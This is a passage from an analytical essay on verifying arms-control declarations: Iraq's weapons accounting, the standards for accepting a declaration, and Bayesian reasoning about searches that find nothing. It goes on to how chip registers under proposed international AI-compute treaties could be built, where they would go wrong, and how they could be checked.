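Hans Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, explained to the Security Council in January 2003 why this was hard to accept. For example, Iraq said it had produced about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but had no convincing evidence of the destruction. An air force document also suggested that Iraq had used fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared, leaving about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. In February Blix warned the Council not to jump to the conclusion that this agent still existed, though he could not rule it out.

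To find physical proof, Iraqi workers dug up fragments of biological bombs at a disposal site, and officials proposed testing the soil where they said Iraq had poured out anthrax and VX, a nerve agent. UNMOVIC's experts doubted that such tests could show how much agent had gone into the ground twelve years earlier.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the American government, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed its remaining biological agents soon afterwards. The group found a few chemical munitions from before 1991, but no stockpile. It also found no nuclear weapons programme, the same conclusion the IAEA's inspectors had reached before the war.

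Much of the mistake came from the phrase "unaccounted for". It describes a gap in the evidence, but people began to treat the figure as an estimate of Iraq's stock. Iraq would have had no genuine records of destroying its anthrax if it had secretly kept it, and might well have had none if it had secretly poured it away, so the missing records couldn't show which had happened. Iraq's history of lying justified suspicion, but its officials could no longer remove it by telling the truth.

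Kelley rejects the common explanation that Saddam Hussein wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to believe he might still have such weapons. Iraq said plainly that its nuclear work had ended in 1991, and in 2002 and 2003 it did what it could to help the inspectors prove it. Kelley's evidence is strong for the nuclear programme but weaker for chemical and biological weapons. Secret reactors and uranium plants are large and leave traces, and samples from Iraq's rivers had helped show that it was not producing plutonium. A state can make anthrax in a small building with ordinary equipment, so inspectors who find no sign of a biological weapons programme can be much less sure that none exists.

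### Three standards of acceptance

Deciding how much confidence is enough is "ultimately a political judgment", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The judgment depends on the benefits of the agreement, the trust between the parties and what they could do about a violation. Governments usually apply one of three standards, and much of the argument over Iraq came from people applying different ones.

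The strictest standard for accepting a declaration is that no gap may remain unexplained. This standard gives officials the least room to overlook a problem for political reasons, and it prevents a state from getting a false declaration accepted by describing each gap as minor. It suits items that inspectors can count. If a treaty allows 700 missiles, each with its own identifying number, there is seldom a good reason for one to be missing.

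However, honest states would fail this standard for nuclear material or old programmes. The United States couldn't explain 2.8 tonnes of its plutonium, and Britain had more than its books showed. The standard also lets a government that opposes acceptance hold out indefinitely by finding another question, and a state that expects this has less reason to cooperate. Kelley says that as late as 2003 the United States kept pressing the IAEA's team to state publicly that there were "unsettled issues", and that it chose minor ones that nobody was likely to resolve.

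A more lenient standard requires only that no militarily important gap remain. In a well-known version, Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, told the US Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. This standard ties the amount of checking to the purpose of the treaty. It explains why American senators could tolerate large errors in the count of Soviet tanks, and why a country with thousands of warheads need not worry about a few kilograms of a rival's plutonium.

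It is hard to decide which discrepancies are important. For a state that has promised to have no nuclear weapons, even one bomb matters, but one bomb's worth of plutonium is far less than the measurement error at a large plant. If the parties publish a threshold for acceptable discrepancies, they also tell a cheating state how much it can safely hide.

The IAEA's broader conclusion follows a third standard, overall consistency. The agency can draw this conclusion if everything it knows about a state fits together, with no major contradictions or unexplained anomalies. A missing record doesn't rule out acceptance if other evidence covers the same events, so South Africa could meet this standard.

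This standard makes lying harder, because a state that misstates how many warheads it assembled must also falsify its figures for the plutonium in them, the reactor fuel that produced it and the waste left behind. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative concedes that a false declaration could fit everything inspectors know at first. Cochran's calculation for South Africa shows that two very different stocks can be consistent with the same evidence. Outsiders also can't easily tell why analysts found one state's account consistent and another's not.

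The three standards can give different answers for the same declaration:

| | South Africa, September 1993 | Iraq, early 2003 | American plutonium account, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unexplained gap | Fails: larger enrichment plant, natural uranium | Fails: anthrax, chemical bombs | Fails: 2.8 tonnes |
| No militarily important gap | Passes if the operating records are genuine | Undecided | Passes, given the size of the American arsenal |
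| Overall consistency | Passes | Nuclear part passes, the rest undecided | Passes |

Overall consistency is the best general standard because it is the only one of the three that an honest state with a long nuclear history can realistically meet and that still requires verifiers to take small contradictions seriously. Verifiers can use the other two more narrowly, by insisting on no unexplained gap for numbered items and by using military importance to decide which discrepancies to investigate first.

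### What a search that finds nothing is worth

A simple calculation shows how much an unsuccessful search should reassure anyone. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has a hidden stock, and that a search would find the stock 70 per cent of the time if it existed. Out of 100 such states, 20 have a hidden stock, and searches expose 14 of them. The other six look the same as the 80 honest states. If a search finds nothing, the chance that the state has a hidden stock is therefore 6 in 86, or about 7 per cent:

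(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. A second search with the same 70 per cent chance of success would reduce the 7 per cent to about 2 per cent, but only if its chance of success didn't depend on why the first one failed. If both teams visit the same list of buildings and the stock is somewhere else, the second search adds almost no information.

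The result also depends on how suspicious an official was initially. An official who began with a 60 per cent suspicion would still have a 31 per cent suspicion after the first search. To reduce it to 7 per cent, the search would have needed a 95 per cent chance of success. Two reasonable people can therefore read the same inspection report and disagree about whether to accept the declaration. After Iraq's earlier lies, many officials had good reason to begin with a high level of suspicion.

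The same method shows that Iraq's missing records should have added little to the suspicion that it had kept a hidden stock. Suppose that 95 per cent of states that kept a hidden stock would have no records of destroying it, and that 90 per cent of states that secretly destroyed theirs would also have none. The absence of records then raises the probability of a hidden stock only from 20 to 21 per cent.

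Whether 7 per cent is low enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the remaining chance of a hidden stock, H the harm from accepting a false declaration, and W the harm from rejecting a true one. Acceptance is the better choice if

p × H < (1 − p) × W

If accepting a false declaration is ten times as harmful as rejecting a true one, the verifier should accept a declaration when the probability that it is false is below about 9 per cent, so 7 per cent is low enough. If it is 20 times as harmful, the limit is just under 5 per cent, and a verifier at 7 per cent should search again. People tend to think only about the harm of accepting a false declaration because a hidden nuclear weapon is so dangerous, but in Iraq the harm of rejecting a true one included a war.

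All these numbers are guesses, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative considers it impossible to quantify how much confidence a full set of verification measures provides. The calculation is still useful because it shows whether officials disagree about p, in which case they need more evidence, or about H and W, in which case they could agree on every fact and still reach opposite decisions.

### Keeping an accepted baseline valid

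A verifier accepts a declaration as of a particular date. To rely on it later, inspectors need continuity of knowledge, meaning unbroken assurance that what they have verified has not changed. If they have measured the plutonium in a store and put a seal on the door, an intact seal a year later saves them from measuring everything again. If someone has broken the seal or switched off a surveillance camera, the inspectors have to repeat at least part of the work.

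The Nuclear Threat Initiative sets out what such monitoring covers. If a state declares D warheads and dismantles R of them, while hiding U from the start and secretly making M more, its total is

(D − R) + U + M

Inspectors learn only about D − R from seals and tags on declared warheads. This information is still valuable if the state later admits to the hidden warheads, because inspectors can add those warheads to a count they trust instead of starting again.

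South Africa's uranium had no such continuity before September 1991, because workers had melted down the bombs before any inspector arrived. The inspectors could reconnect the metal to the bombs only because both organisations had recorded the transfers. In Iraq, the IAEA built up good continuity between 1994 and 1998 through about 1,500 visits and interviews and a list of machine tools by serial number. It lost much of this continuity when inspections stopped, and in 2002 it had to check whether anything had restarted. In 2022, Iran removed IAEA cameras from workshops that made centrifuge parts, and the agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges the country had.

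### Conditions for accepting a baseline

The failures in this record suggest nine conditions that a baseline should meet before anyone relies on it.

1. The parties agree on definitions and on the date the declaration describes. The Soviet Union left its naval infantry out of its CFE figures because the treaty did not settle whether they counted. It left 72 SS-23 missiles out of its INF declaration because it said it had given them away before signing.

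2. Inspectors can identify each item. In Iraq they used building numbers from American maps, and Iraqi officials adopted the same numbers in their answers. When documents with Iraq's own numbers came to light, the officials refused to explain how the two systems matched, and inspectors often couldn't tell which building a document described. For warheads, the Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests using serial numbers. If production records show that a state made a certain warhead and nothing shows that it dismantled or tested it, inspectors can ask to see it.

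3. Inspectors check random samples, including samples of waste and leftovers, and they also check their own laboratories. South Africa's poorly measured tails caused most of the uncertainty in its balance. In Iraq, contamination at the IAEA produced false results, which led to accusations of work that had not taken place.

4. The state provides a production history that also covers what it used, lost and destroyed. Iraq's secret destruction in 1991 left a hole in its history that it could never fill.

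5. Inspectors can go beyond the declared sites. Before 1991 they routinely visited three declared facilities in Iraq, while much of the weapons programme was elsewhere.

6. The verifier has information that doesn't come from the declaring state. American intelligence knew that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim in Iraq was also producing uranium concentrate, but according to Kelley the IAEA did not.

7. Continuity of knowledge begins as soon as inspectors verify something, and evidence they have not yet examined stays where it is. North Korea destroyed such evidence when it hurriedly unloaded its reactor in 1994.

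8. The state has a route for correcting mistakes, and the parties use it early. The INF Treaty had a commission for such disputes, but Mayhew and colleagues attribute the treaty's collapse partly to the parties' failure to make full use of it. They recommend raising concerns in private at first, because governments find it much harder to change their positions once a dispute is public.

9. The verifier states in advance what standard it will apply and what evidence would meet it. Iraq had no agreed way to satisfy the Security Council about anthrax it had poured into the ground. A stated standard could have specified what to do when records no longer existed, for example by accepting separate interviews with the workers, remains at the disposal site and purchase records for the ingredients, if all three supported the same quantity.

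## What a declaration of compute would count, and where it would go wrong

Some of the most detailed plans for declaring AI chips come from people who want to halt the development of more advanced AI. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that fears superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training runs, the long computations that create or change an AI model. The treaty would ban runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Inspectors can't check what a chip is doing until they know where it is, so each state would first have to declare its chips.

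A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would assign verification to a new international agency. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would do much of it themselves.

Declarations could also serve a much milder agreement. Scher and colleagues sketch an early stage in which the two countries would confidentially tell each other once a year where their data centres are, what their most important AI systems can do, and what hardware those systems run on. They concede that the political will for the full treaty doesn't exist yet.

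Under the full treaty, each state would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between them, or work together on a task. A company with three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would therefore have to declare them.

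The deadline looks too short even by MIRI's own timetable. MIRI expects authorities to register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. An honest state could list most of its computing power by the deadline and still submit an incomplete register.

### Is 16 chips too low a threshold?

The number 16 follows from the limits on training. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to do three amounts of computation. It uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that the chips run at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format.

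| H100-equivalents | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 160 years |
| 760 | 4 hours | 15 days | 21 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 40,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 5 months |

Sixteen chips could complete the smallest training run that needs approval in about a week, but would take two years to complete one large enough to be banned. They also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident. Scher and colleagues did not set it lower partly because small clusters are hard to find. They think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100.

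An obvious objection is that 16 is far too low. The largest training runs known in late 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 50 per cent use 16 of them would need

5 × 10^26 / (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) ≈ 6.25 × 10^10 seconds

or about 2,000 years. (The table gives half that because 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast.) Even if better algorithms cut the work tenfold, 64 chips would still need about 50 years. On this view, the threshold could be four times as high without letting anyone near the frontier.

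The arithmetic is right, but a run of 5 × 10^26 operations is 500 times larger than the draft allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because algorithms improve. They cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, they would fall 500-fold in less than six years, which is why the draft also restricts research on algorithms.

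A low threshold also makes it harder to hide a large stock by splitting it up. To keep 40,000 H100s in undeclared clusters of 16, a state would need 2,500 sites. With a threshold of 1,000, it would need only 40, which a small organisation could run in secret. Both drafts forbid splitting clusters to escape the rule, but a state willing to hide chips would presumably ignore that ban.

The threshold should therefore depend on what the agreement limits. A threshold of 16 is defensible if the ban starts at 10^24 operations. An agreement meant only to track the largest projects could set the threshold nearer 1,000 and still cover most of the world's computing power. Far fewer owners would then file declarations and make mistakes in them.

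### What counts as a chip

A state could declare its data centres and their total capacity, or the chips inside them. Data centres are easier to list and keep track of than chips, but an operator can double a building's capacity by replacing the chips without changing its exterior. Counting chips by model and serial number avoids this problem but raises several others.

Chips in storage matter because the stock is growing so fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, reports in *AI chips* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold left the makers in the last three months. If installation takes three months, a state that declares only working chips will report about a fifth less than a state with the same chips that declares all deliveries, and both declarations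 will be correct. A register that is 90 days old could also be about a fifth too low.

The MIRI draft counts broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. This keeps broken chips in the declared total, but a looser rule would let a state declare working chips broken and install them elsewhere. A looser rule could also leave a state unable to prove what it had scrapped, as happened to Iraq.

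How many older chips an owner could leave undeclared depends on how the threshold is worded. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has a bit less than a third of the H100's computing power, but its larger version has the same 80 GB of memory. The sister draft counts only computing power, so an owner could keep 50 A100s undeclared. The MIRI draft also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread a training run over many small clusters. Under that draft, the owner would have to declare a cluster of only 17 of the 80 GB A100s.

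Neither draft exempts consumer hardware, because no clear line separates AI chips from other fast processors. A film studio with a few hundred gaming cards might exceed the threshold without owning any data-centre chips, and might not know that a treaty on AI applied to it. Leaving such hardware out of a declaration would be more like Egypt's failure to declare laboratory experiments than like hiding an arsenal.

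Converting different chips into H100-equivalents adds another source of error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's top speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft uses 16-bit speed, or speed multiplied by the number of bits. These methods usually agree, because most chips run twice as fast when the numbers they process are half as long, but they all measure theoretical speed. Running AI agents also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A state could therefore declare its H100-equivalents correctly and still give others a poor idea of what its chips can do. It would be safer for states to declare how many chips of each model they have and let the verifier do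 the conversion.

### Whose chips are they?

Suppose a Singaporean company buys 10,000 chips, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to a company in Beijing. If Malaysia declares chips by location, Singapore by owner and China by user, all three countries will declare the same 10,000 chips. None of them will declare the chips if Malaysia goes by owner, Singapore by user and China by location.

Most developers of frontier AI don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a machine's location doesn't show who uses it, since customers can work over the internet. Colossus 1, the largest AI data centre in the world when it opened in 2024, belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a rival of SpaceXAI, as the user.

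The US government ran into this problem with its export controls. From October 2023, companies headquartered in China could not buy the most advanced American chips, even through third countries. Many rented the chips instead, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Commerce Department that selling computing capacity fell outside the controls because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology.

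Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the amount at about 760 H100s. Linked data centres are counted together, and access through an intermediary also counts. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the duty can arise long after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia loses a Japanese customer and takes on a Chinese one, its operator may need a licence for chips that haven't moved. According to ChinaTalk, the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia.

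A Chinese declaration that listed only chips in China could be accurate and still omit a large part of the computing power Chinese companies use. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and about a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. The figure is uncertain, since ChinaTalk's earlier estimate, in April, was more than a third of the total.

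The dispute over the old rule also shows that the interpretation of a definition can change after a declarant has reported honestly. The Commerce Department now maintains that its 2023 wording banned such rentals all along, according to National Law Review. A company that had reported its exports under the earlier reading would now have incorrect reports on file.

Location is the best basis for a declaration because a chip is in only one place at a time and inspectors can go there. A declaration based on use would be closer to what most governments worry about, but use can change with a contract, and a landlord may not know how the chips are being used. States could declare chips by location and add notes on owners and large users, much as the plutonium guidelines in INFCIRC/549 have separate entries for foreign-owned material.

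### The records that exist now

The companies that make and own the chips have the best records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The United States could probably compile most of its declaration from a few firms' asset registers, but the rest of its stock would take much longer.

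Outsiders have less information, so Epoch AI estimates chip sales from financial reports, prices and press coverage for five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed some of its shipments, and least confident in its Amazon figures. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates, according to its *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. Most of the 90 per cent ranges run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The figures cover chips delivered, including any that have not been installed or have since been scrapped.

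Even careful analysts make mistakes when counting chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its figures for chip owners because it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category called "Other". The error had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the world total.

A government may know little about the chips on its own territory. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Malaysia plans a law that would make data centres disclose how many AI chips they import, where they operate, how much electricity they use and who their largest customers are. Johari did not say whether data centres would also have to give models and serial numbers or accept inspections, according to Tom's Hardware's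 *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*.

The Malaysian plan has two gaps. It covers only chips subject to American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), so a hall full of Chinese chips would not be registered. Some operators also rent out only floor space and power, and may not know who uses the machines.

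American export licences name a buyer and a destination at the time of sale, but they don't record where the chip goes afterwards. The November rule adds monthly reports on some exports to five countries, including Malaysia. Exporters must report the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date, but apparently not serial numbers. The public record for China is even less complete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats published data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound.

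This is enough for a rough world total. Epoch AI's figures imply about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at recent growth rates the total would be well over 40 million a year later. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself.

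### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate averages the results of two methods.

One method starts with the chips that indictments and press investigations allege were smuggled, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About 90 per cent of these come from two cases that no court has settled, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out chips. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade, with a median of 25 per cent, partly because that is the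 detection rate for tax evasion. This method gives an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method is based on sellers inside China. Epoch AI takes a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024, multiplies it by annual sales of roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each, and adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. After a similar calculation for 2025, the total comes to 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

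Earlier estimates overlap with these. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, whose stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, though it called these data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at ChinaTalk later put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The ChinaTalk figure built on CNAS's, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method to count sellers.

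Customs data offer a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling banned chips isn't illegal in China, so importers there had less reason to lie to customs than exporters in Malaysia did. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit.

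If China ever declared its chips, it would have to decide whether to include the smuggled ones. American investigators would be able to use the serial numbers to trace which buyers had passed them on, so a truthful declaration could close the supply route and expose the people who ran it. A government might leave the chips out for that reason, even if it had no secret AI project. The United States couldn't easily catch the omission, because its best public estimates span a range of more than a million H100-equivalents. It also overestimated undeclared Soviet equipment in 1990, which is another reason to treat its estimates with caution.

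### A chip balance

Chips can be accounted for in much the same way as plutonium. In one small case, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to a press investigation quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might be in China, in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't visit, and the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of the number diverted is zero.

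Now take an invented country. Chip makers report shipping 1,000,000 chips to it over several years. Companies there have re-exported 50,000 and scrapped 30,000, so it should have 920,000. It declares 880,000:

1,000,000 − 50,000 − 30,000 − 880,000 = 40,000 missing

Suppose the standard deviations are 10,000 for shipments, 5,000 for re-exports, 9,000 for scrapped chips and 2,000 for the declared stock. If the errors are independent, the combined error is

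√(10,000² + 5,000² + 9,000² + 2,000²) ≈ 14,500

The gap is about 2.8 times the combined error. Under the IAEA's convention for nuclear material, it would be significant at a threshold of 2σ but not at 3σ. If better scrapping records halved the error in the scrapping estimate, the combined error would fall to about 12,200 and the gap would exceed 3σ as well.

This check depends on getting shipment records from the chipmakers. If the verifier had only an outside estimate with the uncertainty typical of Epoch AI's sales figures, the error in shipments would be about 250,000 chips, too large to detect 40,000 missing ones.

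These errors are also easier to trace than those in a plutonium balance. Nobody can recover the exact weight of plutonium that went into a waste drum in 1960, but a missing chip has a serial number, a buyer and an invoice. Investigators can use these records to trace each of the 40,000 missing chips to a warehouse, a scrapyard or a false customs form. They can use the statistical test to decide whether to start the search, and should no longer need it if the search goes well.

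The balance can't reveal chips that never entered the shipment figures. If smugglers had brought in another 40,000 and the country had left those out of its declaration too, the gap would be the same.

How much the gap matters depends on which chips are missing. If all 40,000 were A100s, they would equal about 13,000 H100s. Epoch AI's totals imply that a B200, a newer Nvidia model, is worth about 2.5 H100s, so 40,000 B200s would equal 100,000 H100s, as much as the largest data centre in the world had in September 2024.

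Even 40,000 H100s, if assembled into one cluster, could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in seven hours. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024, in less than a day, and complete a run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about five months. But they could not keep up with the leading companies. Epoch AI finds that the largest site had 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months. On that trend it would reach about 1.7 million by December 2026, and the missing chips would amount to a little over 2 per cent of that. A hidden cluster could also run existing models, which a limit on training would not cover.

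### Chips compared with plutonium and missiles

Like missiles, chips are countable and come from very few factories. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the machines needed to print them. The records of a few companies could therefore provide a check on declarations of chips, as the inspectors at the Votkinsk gate did for missiles. The main exception is China's own chip industry, which outsiders would most want to check because they know least about its output.

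Chips are much harder to track than missiles once they leave the factory. Governments own missiles, and there is no legal market for used ones. Universities, banks and start-ups buy AI chips, and a dealer can resell a few hundred of them to strangers. A chip is also small enough to carry in a suitcase, and a server full of them looks like any other server.

Plutonium gives off radiation and leaves particles that inspectors can find on a wall years later. A running cluster draws a lot of power and gives off heat, but a chip stored in a box does neither. An empty hall keeps no comparable trace of the chips it once held.

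Chips also go out of date within a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands. In an open race, old omissions become less serious because a hidden stock shrinks as a share of the total with each new generation of chips. But under a halt, hidden chips would stay important for as long as they worked, since nobody could lawfully build anything much more powerful. If algorithms still improved threefold a year despite the ban on research, 40,000 undeclared chips could do as much after one year as 120,000 could at the start of the halt, and as much as 360,000 after two.

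## How a declaration of compute could be verified

A declaration of compute, like one of plutonium or missiles, must be both correct and complete. Most proposed agreements would also limit what the chips may do, which is harder to check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a state planning to cheat will do so wherever inspectors are least likely to notice. Even perfect monitoring of declared chips is therefore of little use if inspectors are poor at finding undeclared ones.

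### Checking the declared chips

Four methods could test whether the declared entries are correct:

| Method | What it shows | Access needed | Usable today? | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and reading serial numbers | Declared chips are at the declared site | Inspectors inside the data centre | Yes | Layout, hardware, links between chips |
| Cameras and seals | Counted chips have not left | Permanent equipment on site | Yes | Deliveries, staff movements |
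| Power measurement | Roughly how many chips are running | A meter or the utility's records | Only roughly | How hard the chips work, and when |
| Location checks built into chips | A chip is within a certain distance of a known server | No entry to the building, but suitable chips or software | No | A chip's general location |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey for MIRI, suggests that governments could start with the simplest method immediately. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras. They wouldn't have to check every chip. If 100 of a site's 10,000 declared chips are false, the IAEA's sampling formula shows that inspectors would need to check about 295 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. If only ten are false, they would need to check about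 2,600.

Inspectors may have to take a working server apart to read the serial number off a chip, and the server's owner will resist that. Software can report the number in seconds, but it runs on a machine the host controls, so inspectors would want to confirm some of the numbers by eye.

Cameras and seals provide continuity of knowledge after the count. Data centres already have security cameras, and Baker and colleagues suggest adding ones that reveal tampering, like those the IAEA uses. Cameras that cover only the doors and loading bays would expose less than cameras pointed at the servers. For new data centres, Baker and colleagues propose following the IAEA's practice of visiting during construction to check that the building matches its plans.

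Power measurement is a rougher check. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or about a kilowatt including its share of the server and cooling, so 10,000 of them need about 10 megawatts. If a site declared 10,000 H100s but drew 15 megawatts, the operator would have to explain the difference. But 300 undeclared chips would add only 3 per cent, which normal variation in the workload could easily hide, and power measurement can't detect chips that are switched off. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and considers coarse power monitoring deployable now, but notes that no published study reports how often it would mistake other kinds of computing for AI training.

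Location checks would time a chip's replies to messages from servers in known places. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. A slow reply doesn't mean the chip is far away, since networks cause delays, and the method is too imprecise to distinguish two buildings in the same city. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect that chips would need better protection against tampering first. Older chips would also need a software update, which their owners could decline to install.

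### Looking for undeclared chips

Sampling the declared list can't reveal chips missing from it, but manufacturers keep their own lists. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could pick serial numbers from the manufacturers' shipping records and ask the state to show them each chip or document what happened to it.

Suppose manufacturers have shipped a million chips to a country and 40,000 of them are missing. Inspectors would have to ask to see 74 chips, picked at random, to have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. This is because the chance that n picks include no missing chips is about 0.96^n. If only 1,000 were missing, inspectors would have to ask to see about 3,000 chips for the same chance.

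Scher and colleagues propose that each government collect several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, and that foreign inspectors spot-check a sample of them. The main secret this would put at risk is the manufacturers' customer lists.

This method depends on the factory's records, which is a problem when a state makes its own chips. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 silicon wafers with 60 chips on each, and between 50 and 60 per cent of the chips work. It has made between 300,000 and 360,000 working chips, so inspectors who know the number of wafers but not the success rate could miss 60,000. The manufacturer knows the rate but will want to keep it secret. Inspectors could instead count finished chips as they leave the plant, as American inspectors counted missiles at Votkinsk, but this wouldn't help with chips made earlier. AI chips also need high-bandwidth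 memory, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) counts only three firms that make it. Inspectors could therefore compare a country's chip output with its memory purchases, which should roughly match.

Satellite detection doesn't depend on anyone's records. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs cooling towers or very large chillers, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres. It also gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. At a tenth of the size, the cooling equipment looks much like that of an ordinary commercial building.

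The evidence for this limit is thin and comes mainly from an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The hit rate also doesn't count false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand of a country's 100,000 large buildings, inspectors would have to rule out 100 sites.

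Electricity data has a similar limit. AI clusters tend to draw a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. But the same source estimated 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the needs of 100 H100s. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to confirm that it is still operating as one. All this requires the utilities' help, which a state that is hiding something may not allow.

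A data centre also needs transformers, chillers and people to install them. Baker and colleagues suggest using the suppliers' documents, and Scher and colleagues would interview builders and cooling technicians. An order for cooling equipment that matches no declared building would be a good reason to ask questions.

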